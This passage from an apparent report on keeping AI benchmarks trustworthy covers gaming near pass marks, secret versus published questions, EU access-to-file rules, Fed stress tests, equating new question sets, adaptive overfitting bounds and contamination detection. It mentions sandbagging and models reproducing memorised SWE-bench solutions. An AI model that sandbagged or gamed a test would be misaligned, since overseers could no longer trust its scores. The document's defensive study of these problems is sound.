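Randomness can also make gaming less worthwhile near a pass mark. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies people who can pay to improve a score without becoming better qualified. In one example, scores run from 1 to 100, everyone with a true score of at least 50 is qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. If the examiner announces a pass mark of 50, unqualified people at 48 and 49 will pay to reach it. A mark of 52 keeps them out, because even someone at 49 would need three points, which cost as much as acceptance is worth. But qualified people at 50 and 51 then have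 to pay for extra points.

If there is one person at each score, those two people together waste effort worth as much as one acceptance. The examiner could instead accept everyone at 51 or above and hold a lottery that accepts people at 50 two-thirds of the time and people at 49 one-third of the time. The effort of gaining an extra point would then always be worth at least as much as the improvement in someone's chances, so nobody would have a reason to seek one. The examiner would make two-thirds of a mistake on average, which is a smaller loss than the wasted effort if a mistake counts as much as one acceptance. Braverman and Garg show that maximising accuracy minus the effort wasted by qualified people requires this kind of randomness.

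Braverman and Garg also explain why a lottery is hard to use. The law may require the same result for people with the same score. The examiner also has a reason to abandon the lottery once everyone has stopped gaming, because a strict mark of 50 would then be more accurate. If people expect the examiner to switch, they will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg suggest giving the examiner noisier information instead, which is easier to stick to.

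Testing on a random sample of secret questions adds some of this noise while holding every supplier to the same pass mark. However, it would not deter gaming that takes little effort. Near the hospital's pass mark, one extra percentage point can more than double the chance of passing, so a supplier that could gain that point by training on leaked questions would still have a strong reason to do so.

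### Secret questions with a published design

Truong and colleagues recommend that test owners keep the content private and make the design public. To show the harm of public questions, they cite GPT-4's results on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised solutions. They use the SAT as their model. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST similarly keeps the images in its face recognition tests secret while publishing its methods.

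An AI test is harder to keep secret than the SAT because a company that hosts its own model could store every question, while a pupil forgets most of them. Truong and colleagues therefore want test owners to keep replacing the questions and to restrict access to them.

Their proposal needs a change before a law or contract can use it. They would also hide the scoring thresholds and the formula for combining results, because a fixed public formula such as Chatbot Arena's gives developers something to optimise for. But a supplier cannot agree to reach a pass mark it doesn't know. The hospital should publish the mark, the subjects and the grading rules, and keep only the questions and their model answers secret. If it wanted the weights to be uncertain, it could publish both formulas and toss the coin in front of all the suppliers after they had submitted their systems.

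Supporters of full openness object that outsiders cannot reproduce the results of a secret test or study which questions a model failed, whereas anyone with access to the model can rerun a public test to check a reported score. Truong and colleagues describe an alternative in which test owners publish everything and deal with contamination by continually adding and changing questions. This could work for research, but a contract would need the new questions to stay secret until the supplier's system had answered them.

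Publishing the questions also helps people find mistakes in them. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because they were public. If they had been secret, only the test's owner and the people it trusted could have found them, and an owner may be reluctant to disclose defects in its own test. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting independent pharmacists review the question bank under a duty of confidentiality.

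Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Scale AI runs the SEAL rankings and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that the tests and the training data could share patterns, so Scale AI's customers might score better without seeing any of the test questions. They also cite criticism of another benchmarking organisation for taking too long to disclose funding from OpenAI. Critics could search public questions for signs of favouritism, but they can't inspect secret ones, so the best protection then is a test owner that doesn't sell to the companies it tests, or at least discloses that it does.

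Secrecy can also favour developers that have more information. Truong and colleagues describe theoretical work in which groups pool what they know to infer a hidden rule, and liken these groups to developers that combine their scores to work out what is in a fixed secret test. In another model, a hidden rule is less accurate than a published one because the examiner doesn't know what people believe about it. Truong and colleagues base their own case for secrecy on similar models and a handful of case studies, and none of the tests they examined fully matches their proposal. They acknowledge that, in theory, transparency can be better when people respond to a test by really improving.

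### What a company facing a fine can see

People must be able to know a rule before anyone punishes them for breaking it. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't necessarily violate this principle. Drivers know the speed limit without knowing where the cameras are, and a developer can know the subjects, the grading rules and the pass mark without knowing the questions. The law also tolerates some vagueness. Ederer and colleagues mention the view that courts often prefer loosely worded standards to precise rules because loose wording is harder to game.

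But someone accused of breaking a rule must be able to contest the evidence, as a driver can ask whether a traffic camera was working. A developer that fails a secret test will find it hard to check for faulty questions or grading mistakes without seeing the questions.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for testing general-purpose AI models and fining their providers under the AI Act. Suppose the Commission gives a model 1,000 secret questions about cyberattacks, decides that the provider has neglected a serious risk, and plans to fine it. Since the Act sets no pass mark for these models, the score would be evidence that the provider had broken some other duty. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then ask to see the file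 under Article 8, which treats different readers differently:

| Reader | Normal access |
|---|---|
| The provider | Every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out |
| Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider hires and names to the Commission | All documents on the file without redactions, under terms set by the Commission |

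If the findings relied on the test, they would probably mention the report on its results. The provider would get a copy of the report, but the Commission could argue that the questions were confidential and black them out. The outside experts would normally see the questions. They must not be employees of the provider, and they may not use the documents for another purpose or show them to anyone who hasn't signed the terms. The Commission can make them read sensitive documents on its premises. If they think the provider needs a particular document to defend itself, they have one week to ask for a non-confidential version.

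Article 8 also gives the Commission several ways to withhold the questions. In exceptional cases it can keep a document even from the outside experts, if the likely harm to whoever submitted it outweighs its importance to the defence. This exception would fit questions lent by a private test owner better than questions written by the Commission's own staff. For staff-written questions, the Commission might rely on a separate rule that excludes its confidential information and internal documents from access, though it may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. It can also provide redacted documents instead of full access to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative work.

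Article 8 does not mention test questions, so the EU courts may eventually have to decide how it applies to them. The most likely result is that outside experts, but not the provider's own staff, would see the questions. The regulation's preamble refers to the fundamental right of access to one's file, and a court might overturn a fine based mainly on a score that nobody on the provider's side could check.

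The experts might also need to rerun disputed questions on the model. If they did so through the provider's servers, the provider could record the questions. The Commission can make a provider turn off such logging for the Commission's own tests, but Article 8 has no similar rule for tests by the provider's outside experts. Using a question to support a fine may therefore expose it, so a regulator should keep enough unused questions to replace it.

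### The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has already faced pressure to reveal a confidential test. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began testing whether large banks had enough capital to survive a severe recession. Each test starts with a scenario, such as a sharp rise in unemployment. The Fed's models estimate how much each bank would lose, and the result helps set the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold. The scenarios are like test questions, and the models are like the scoring program.

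Banks had long wanted to see how the Fed's stress-test models worked. In December 2024, the Fed promised more transparency, before any court had decided whether the secrecy was lawful. Industry groups sued later that month, complaining that the opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

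In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek comment on publishing the models for the first time, including their equations, variables and assumptions (GRIP, *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*). Under the proposed timetable, the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comment, and publish the final scenarios by 15 February (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025).

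Governor Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that disclosure would help banks game the test, lead to less cautious models and weaker capital requirements, and turn the test into "an ossified exercise".

In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, blamed the delay on the decision to put the models out for comment, and objected that the frozen buffers were out of date. Delays could be a worse problem for an AI regulator that had to consult the public on every new set of questions, because developers might release several models before it finished.

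*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any year since a reform in 2020. Healthier banks or a milder scenario could also have caused the smaller fall, so it isn't good evidence that disclosure had already weakened the test.

The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1, with Barr dissenting. They closely follow the proposals, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and major changes to its models. From 2028 it will also base a bank's buffer on the average of two years' results. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official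 now at the campaign group Better Markets, argued that the stress tests are increasingly hollow, and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements and instead use them as a flexible way to find weaknesses.

It is too early to know how much gaming the new rules will cause, but even if they cause little, publishing AI test questions could be riskier. To do better in a stress test, a bank usually has to change what it owns, perhaps by buying assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and its supervisors can see that. It cannot memorise the answers, whereas an AI developer that has the questions can train a model on them within days. The Fed's experience is therefore a better argument for publishing an AI test's scoring rules than for publishing its questions in advance.

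If the Fed assesses the assets a bank held before the draft scenarios came out, the bank cannot rearrange them for that year's test. An AI regulator could similarly take a copy of a finished model, test it, and publish the questions afterwards. The developer and its critics could then check every question and grade, but the regulator would need new questions for the next model.

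## Held-out variants and how long a hidden test stays useful

A test owner that publishes its questions after each test, or whose questions leak, needs a variant set, which is a set of new questions that measure the same thing at the same difficulty. If the difficulty changes, a weak model can pass or a good one can fail. Even a secret set becomes less reliable with use, because developers learn a little about it from each result.

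### Where new questions come from

| Source of new items | Main cost | How they can leak | Why their difficulty may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write them | Skilled work on every item | Writers adapt published material or sell the same items twice | Writers have different habits |
| A program fills in a template | Low, once someone has written the template | A developer that knows the template can train on its own copies | Some names or numbers make a question harder |
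| Experts use events from after the model's training data ends | Constant new writing | The events enter the next model's training data | Models know less about recent events |
| The owner reserves part of the original pool | The owner pays in advance, and the supply runs out | Anyone who handled the pool may have seen them | Only by chance, if the owner divides the pool at random |

Pharmacists could write the questions for the hospital's medicines test. If each question took 15 minutes to write and check, a 1,000-question test would take 250 hours. If the pharmacists saved time by adapting published cases, the test would have the same weakness as the private genomics test, whose secret questions came from case reports on the web.

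Generating questions from a template takes less work than writing each one by hand. A pharmacist could write one question about whether a patient can take two drugs together, and a program could insert hundreds of pairs with known answers. Textbooks cover some pairs far better than others, so each new set should have the same proportion of well-known and obscure pairs. A supplier that worked out the template could train its chatbot on thousands of such questions. The chatbot might then do well on questions in that form and still miss a dangerous combination that a patient mentioned in passing.

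Using questions about newly approved drugs avoids memorised answers, but these questions partly test whether the chatbot can look up recent information, so a set full of them would measure something different from a set about older drugs.

Of these methods, only randomly dividing one large pool makes two sets equally hard on average without further work. Scores can still differ by chance. A chatbot that is safe 90 percent of the time would typically get scores about 1.3 points apart on two such sets of 1,000 items.

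### Making two sets equally hard

A new test made by the same method as the old one may not be equally difficult. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image-recognition programs. They followed the original method closely, but the programs' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, which they concluded were probably slightly harder. An unchanged pass mark would have failed many programs that were as good as before.

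Equating means adjusting a pass mark so that it represents the same standard on both sets. Exam boards often do this with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions of an exam. Suppose last year's chatbots averaged 92 percent on both the 200 anchor items and the rest of the test. If this year's chatbots average 92 percent on the anchor items but 88 percent on the rest, the new questions are probably about four points harder. If they average 88 percent on both, this year's chatbots are probably worse.

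Anchor items are useful for exams because few pupils take both versions. A model can take both without getting tired or remembering the first, so a tester can run the same reference models on each set, like the expert who replaces a question bank under the sample contract. In linear equating, the tester calculates the average and standard deviation of the reference models' scores, *m*₁ and *s*₁ on the old set and *m*₂ and *s*₂ on the new one. An old pass mark *x* then becomes

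*m*₂ + (*s*₂/*s*₁) × (*x* − *m*₁)

If the reference models average 90 percent on the old set with a standard deviation of 4, and 87 percent on the new set with a standard deviation of 5, the hospital's mark of 91.9 becomes about 89.4.

This calculation goes wrong if the reference models were trained on the old questions. They would do too well on the old set, the new set would look harder than it is, and the tester would lower the pass mark too far. Leaked anchor questions cause the same error. The tester should therefore choose reference models whose training data predates the old questions, and replace some of the anchor questions each time.

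The reference models should also differ from one another, because five models with the same weaknesses provide little more information about a test set's difficulty than one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied a contest in predicting the quality of photographs and inferred that the best entries failed on roughly the same photographs.

### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities, uses a reserved pool of prompts for its safety test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime, suicide and privacy. Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts. MLCommons randomly drew two sets of 12,000 from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category.

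Developers can use the practice set to find problems. A tenth of it is public, and MLCommons provides the rest on request. The official set, which determines the grade, is secret. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and use to look for signs of tuning.

Its contracts barred suppliers from licensing the prompts to anyone else, and it avoided publicly available sources. It did not search the web for copies of the finished prompts, which would have been an easy extra check.

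Most AILuminate grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two small open models that do best on the test and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. A chatbot is graded "Good" if its rate of unacceptable answers is between half and one and a half times the reference rate. A harder set of prompts would tend to raise both rates, so the comparison partly adjusts for differences in difficulty. But the standard will rise as small open models become safer, and a contract requiring a "Good" grade would become stricter without anyone amending it. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1 percent, or 12 unacceptable answers in 12,000.

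MLCommons discourages any technique that is likely to raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and may exclude developers that use one. For example, a developer is not allowed to study the topics in the 12 categories and then train its chatbot to refuse questions about them. Training on the practice prompts would also break the rule if it raised the score without a matching gain in safety. A developer that advertises a result must use the same model, instructions and safety features as in the test.

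MLCommons checks compliance partly by technical means and partly through developers' own declarations. It can permanently ban a system even for an accidental violation. The risk of a ban discourages developers from reporting leaked prompts, as does the repayment rule in the sample contract.

### NIST's sequestered face images

NIST has tested face recognition software for much longer, using images that it keeps from developers. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST often keeps the images secret even after an evaluation ends. Developers send their finished software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers, so the images need not leave the agency.

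*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) states that NIST provides no training images and that the software may not adapt to the images it processes. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all the organisation's tests and deletes its test reports. NIST normally lets a developer submit new software only once every four months, partly to slow down tuning to the test data. It kept that limit for its main face recognition tests when it renamed the programme.

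A limit on attempts fails if a company can enter under several names. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) bans anonymous entries and requires participants to have an organisational email address and a substantial web presence.

But NIST also publishes error rates for different groups of people and types of image, which gives developers far more information than a pass or fail would. With three attempts a year, a developer can still slowly tune its software to the test images.

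### Why a hidden test wears out

Suppose a supplier can change ten features of its medicines chatbot that don't affect patients' safety, such as whether answers begin with a greeting. By luck, each change slightly raises or lowers the score on a particular set of 1,000 questions. If the supplier gets a score after each change and keeps only the changes that raised it, its score will rise even though it has never seen the questions and its patients are no safer.

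Blum and Hardt give an extreme example of this in a contest where entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many entries of random guesses, keeps those that get more than half the labels right, and builds a final entry from their majority vote on each label. Each kept entry is only slightly better than chance, but the vote combines their small advantages. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score, the final entry did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

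This can also happen to an honest analyst. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated data with random labels, so no program could be right more than half the time on new cases. A simulated analyst used 10,000 held-out cases to check which variables seemed to predict the label, built a program from 500 of those variables, and tested it on the same 10,000 cases. The program's measured accuracy was over 63 percent.

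We can bound this effect by counting the models a developer could submit. Suppose the tester reports only a pass or a fail, the *n* items are an independent random sample, and the developer has *k* attempts.

1. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its score is at least *e* above its true rate is at most exp(−2*ne*²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics.
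2. The developer can choose its second model in the light of the first result, so there are two possible second models, one to follow a pass and one to follow a fail. There are four possible third models, and so on. Over *k* attempts, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*k*−1), or 2^*k* − 1, possible models.
3. The chance that at least one of these models has a score overstated by *e* or more is less than the number of models times the chance for each, so it is below 2^*k* × exp(−2*ne*²).
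4. If *d* is the chance of error the tester will accept, setting that expression equal to *d* and solving for *e* gives the worst-case overstatement:

√((*k* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / (2*n*))

With 1,000 items, ten attempts and a 5 percent chance of error, the result is about 7 percentage points.

| Pass-or-fail attempts | Worst case with 1,000 items | Worst case with 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
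| 10 | 7.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 13.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 19.0 points | 8.5 points |

Exact scores reveal more than pass/fail results. A test of 1,000 items has 1,001 possible scores, so the number of possible models grows much faster, and the worst case after ten attempts is about 18 points instead of 7. If only pass or fail is reported and testing stops at the first pass, every earlier result was a fail. Ten attempts can then produce only ten possible models, and the worst case falls to about 5 points.

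The formula is cautious because it covers every possible true rate. For a chatbot that is safe 90 percent of the time, the worst case after ten attempts is just under 4 points by a more precise calculation. If the hospital reused the same 1,000 questions for ten attempts, it would need a pass mark of about 94 percent to be confident that the chatbot was at least 90 percent safe. With new questions each time, about 92.4 percent would be enough. Reusing the questions would save the hospital the cost of 9,000 more, but suppliers would have to build a safer chatbot to be reasonably sure of passing.

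For a capability ceiling, the same formula limits how far a developer can push a score below the model's true rate by using earlier results to choose between versions. But it does not protect against sandbagging, because a developer can make a model answer badly without knowing anything about the questions. It also does not apply once questions have leaked.

### Two ways to reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the last. A tester could use it like this:

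1. Choose a step, such as two percentage points.
2. Score each new version privately.
3. If the score beats the best reported so far by more than the step, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

A supplier that starts at 80 percent can get at most ten new scores, however many versions it submits. It would not learn that adding a greeting had raised its score by half a point. Blum and Hardt prove that the worst-case error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, while with ordinary scores it can grow with the square root. Another version of the Ladder sets the step automatically. It compares the new entry's result on each item with the previous best entry's, and requires an improvement of more than one standard error.

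The Ladder is meant for leaderboards and would need adapting for a contract, because it would repeat the old, higher score if an update made the chatbot less safe. A tester should therefore use it only for feedback during development and never report an old pass as the result for a new version. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so a supplier and its subsidiaries should share one account.

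Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, which they call Thresholdout, needs a practice set as well as a hidden one:

1. Set a tolerance, such as four points, and a budget of corrections, such as 20.
2. Score each version on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the tolerance, report the practice score, which the developer could have worked out itself.
4. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with a little random noise added, and deduct one from the budget.
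5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The tester also adds noise to the tolerance so that the developer cannot find the exact boundary. A developer that makes real improvements will usually score about the same on both sets and use little of the budget, while one that trains on the practice questions will score much higher on those and use up the budget quickly. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 percent result. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them reveal a large gap.

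AILuminate's two sets would suit this method because they come from the same pool. But a reported score can be wrong by about the tolerance. A chatbot that scored 93 percent on the practice set and 90 percent on the hidden set would get a reported score of 93 percent, which is above the hospital's pass mark. The final decision should therefore rest on a separate set of questions.

### Reusing medical test data

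Makers of medical AI have a strong reason to reuse test data, because each new test set requires patients' records and experts to label them. Innolitics, which advises medical software companies, warns that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may ask a company that reused its data carelessly to collect a new test set, at a cost of perhaps $100,000 to $500,000.

The question became more pressing in March 2023, when the FDA published draft guidance on letting manufacturers update AI devices under a plan submitted in advance. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes experiments by Gossmann and colleagues (2021), who repeatedly modified several kinds of model and tested them on the same small dataset. Measured performance rose well above true performance. Thresholdout reduced this overestimate but made the reported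 scores less certain.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues at the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco, later studied a simpler procedure in which the developer learns only whether each update is approved. Their 2022 paper, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer that tried to tune 50 updates to a test set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every approval would be a mistake. A tester that allowed each update a 10 percent chance of wrongful approval and ignored the earlier tests approved at least one inferior model in 75 percent of simulations.

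The simulation measured a model's performance as the chance that it ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it. By the end, the tester would have concluded that this chance had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

The obvious correction, dividing the total 10 percent chance of error equally among all the possible models, is safe, but most of the allowance goes to models that nobody will build, so good updates fail. Feng and colleagues let the developer assign more of the allowance to the models it is likely to submit, and pass an approved model's share on to later ones. In a second simulation, a developer could submit up to 15 updates, most of them improvements, for testing on 800 cases. An average of two updates passed under equal division, compared with between 4.5 and 5.5 under the better methods.

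The most successful method required the developer to say in advance how it expected to update the model. A supplier that gave the hospital such a plan could similarly get more good updates approved without increasing the risk to patients.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and used their training and test databases. In a passage quoted by Innolitics, the agency advises manufacturers that want to reuse test data to control their staff's access to results for individual cases and groups of patients, with a "firewall" if necessary. Otherwise, engineers could see which cases the software got wrong and tune it to them. Innolitics reports that many start-ups let their engineers open the test data and keep no record of when they used it.

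### Why competitions show less damage

Ordinary competitions have stayed far from the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence that entrants had substantially tuned their work to the data behind the public scores. In Recht and colleagues' study, programs that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, which would be unlikely if their progress had come mainly from tuning to the old ones.

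Blum and Hardt found the same in the photograph contest, which had 1,785 valid entries from 200 teams. The differences between public and final scores could be explained by chance, and the Ladder would have produced almost the same ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a hidden set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

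A supplier facing a legal threshold has different incentives from a Kaggle competitor. Tuning to the public score on Kaggle is useless because the prize depends on other data, but a supplier that tunes its chatbot to the hospital's questions gets the contract. Small errors also matter more near a pass mark, and a low average overstatement across many contests is weak evidence of how much one determined company could inflate its score. The evidence from competitions suggests that an honest supplier's score would be overstated by much less than 7 points, but a regulator or buyer can't assume that every supplier is honest.

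### When to retire a question

Like the grounds for replacing a whole test, the rule for retiring questions should be in place before the first result. A workable rule has four parts:

- **Exposure.** Retire a question as soon as the developer could have read or stored it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, this normally means after one use.
- **Outdated answers.** Retire a question when its correct answer changes, for example after a new safety warning about a drug.
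- **Number of results.** If the tester runs the model itself and the questions have not leaked, count every result the developer receives, including failures and informal feedback. Retire the whole set before the number of pass-or-fail results exceeds (2*ne*² − ln(1/*d*)) / ln 2, where *e* is the largest overstatement the pass mark allows for.
- **Easy questions.** Keep a question even if every system now answers it correctly. Removing easy questions makes the test harder, so the owner would have to equate the pass mark again.

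If the tester accepts a 5 percent chance of error and a margin of five percentage points, a hidden test of 5,000 questions can reliably give a developer 31 pass-or-fail results, while a test of 1,000 questions can give only two. This limit applies to each developer separately, as long as developers don't share their results. It is much lower if the tester reports exact scores.

The owner can publish the retired questions or add them to the practice set. It should have the next hidden set written and equated before the current one reaches its limit. Otherwise, it will have to either delay a supplier's update or allow another attempt on an overused test.

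## Detecting that a model was tuned to the test

Retiring questions on a schedule limits what a supplier can learn from a test, but the hospital can't use it to find out whether a particular supplier trained on the questions. An auditor can look for signs of this in the training data, in the model's answers or in its scores. With any of these methods, the auditor may accuse an honest developer or miss a dishonest one.

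| Method | What the auditor needs | Common cause of a false alarm | Common cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | A full copy of the data | The question and a training document quote the same source | Someone reworded the question |
| Ask the model to reproduce questions | Ordinary use of the model | The missing words are easy to guess | The model learned the answer but not the wording |
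| Measure the probability the model gives to the questions | The model's probabilities for each fragment of text | The comparison questions differ in style or date | Rewording, or reinforcement learning |
| Compare scores on public and fresh questions | Ordinary use of the model, plus fresh questions | The fresh questions are harder | Training improved the answers to every question of that type |

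### Searching the training data

An auditor with the training data can search it for the test questions. The usual search flags any document that shares a long run of text with a question, such as 13 consecutive words. Searching for a canary string is easier, because nobody would write such a marker by chance. However, people who copy questions to another website often omit the marker, and a page that merely discusses the marker will also match. A shared run of text doesn't prove that the model saw the question either, since a medicines question and a training document may both quote the same drug leaflet.

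Most of these searches miss test problems that have been reworded. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for test problems in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picked out the passages closest to each test problem. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test problem.

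They found at least one such match for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and for 76 percent of the problems they took from Codeforces. No single filter they tried, including those AI developers have publicly described, removed more than 6.5 percent of the matching pairs. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data Olmo's developers had already filtered. The developers have since corrected that mistake.

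Some of these matches would be hard to hold against a supplier. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any programming teacher might set. The sample contract defines a close copy more narrowly, covering only translation, rewording, and changes of names or numbers. The judge model also made mistakes, accepting up to 5.5 percent of the pairs the researchers considered unrelated and missing 30 percent of one kind of Codeforces match. A person should therefore check any match before the hospital relies on it.

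A search also covers only the data the developer hands over. A developer that trained on a leaked file can leave it out, so a search that finds nothing is only as reliable as the developer's records.

### Asking the model to reproduce the questions

An auditor without access to the training data can give the model the start of a test question and see whether it supplies the rest. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), an early study of this kind, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way on seven datasets. GPT-4, when shown a few examples, came closest to human judgements of whether the output copied the original, but this way of judging did not separate exact copies from near copies.

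A model can also complete a question it has never seen if the ending is obvious. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this happens with seven open models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models. None of the models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when shown the first 60 percent, but they did so in 8.6 percent of cases when shown 80 percent. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to guess.

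Many auditors show a model the start of a question and count the question as memorised if the model's continuation overlaps heavily with the real ending. This produces more false alarms than requiring an exact match, especially when little of the question is left to complete. On a well-known mathematics set, Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, seemed to have memorised 31.5 percent of the problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5 percent of those with at least 25 left. Anand recommends showing no more than 60 percent of a question, leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, and preferring exact matches.

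As another safeguard, Anand gives the same questions to models from other companies. If those models can also complete a question, its ending is probably predictable. This correction lowered the share of suspect problems from 22.6 to 11.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 8.0 to 1.6 percent for Olmo 3, which leaves a clear difference between the two.

The method also seems to miss contamination that a model inherits. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the same mathematics problems exactly. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6 percent. The new model may have kept the advantage while losing the exact wording, but Anand calls the result consistent with missed contamination, not proof of it.

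### OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used a more persistent version of this method on SWE-bench Verified, the older set of coding tasks that it stopped recommending before it audited SWE-Bench Pro. The set has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a real bug and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. The original fix is public and serves as the reference solution.

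According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the first signs of contamination were in the company's own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task from the Django project, the hidden checks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which is information found in the project's release notes but not in the task.

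OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference solution and hidden checks. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions, the model's standing instructions and even the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new information about the task had appeared, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. Because GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have given them away, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

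All three models reproduced details that they could hardly have guessed:

- GPT-5.2 received a short piece of one task description and produced the exact repair, including a new condition that checks for a missing username or password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another repair had changed, recalled the four lines of code involved, and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word.
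- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It gave details of the description, the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen those repairs, but weaker evidence that anyone had trained them on the benchmark, because a model trained on Django's public code would have seen the same repairs. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model could reproduce, so nobody can use the study to correct a score. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete repair word for word. This makes it less likely that the procedure simply draws out good guesses.

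OpenAI separately audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the hidden checks required the repair to be written in a particular way. In 18.8 percent, the checks tested for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

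OpenAI selected tasks that its model found difficult, so 59.4 percent is not an estimate of the share of faulty tasks in the whole set. The figure amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9. At that level, a further rise could easily come from remembered solutions. Faulty tasks are useful to an investigator because a model that has not seen the solutions might guess one function name that appears only in the hidden checks, but it is unlikely to guess many.

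### Likelihood tests

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the fragments in a passage gives the probability of the passage, and the logarithm of that probability is the passage's log-likelihood. Training raises the log-likelihood of the training text, so a high value may mean the passage was in the training text. It may also mean the passage is simple or full of stock phrases, so the auditor needs another value to compare it with.

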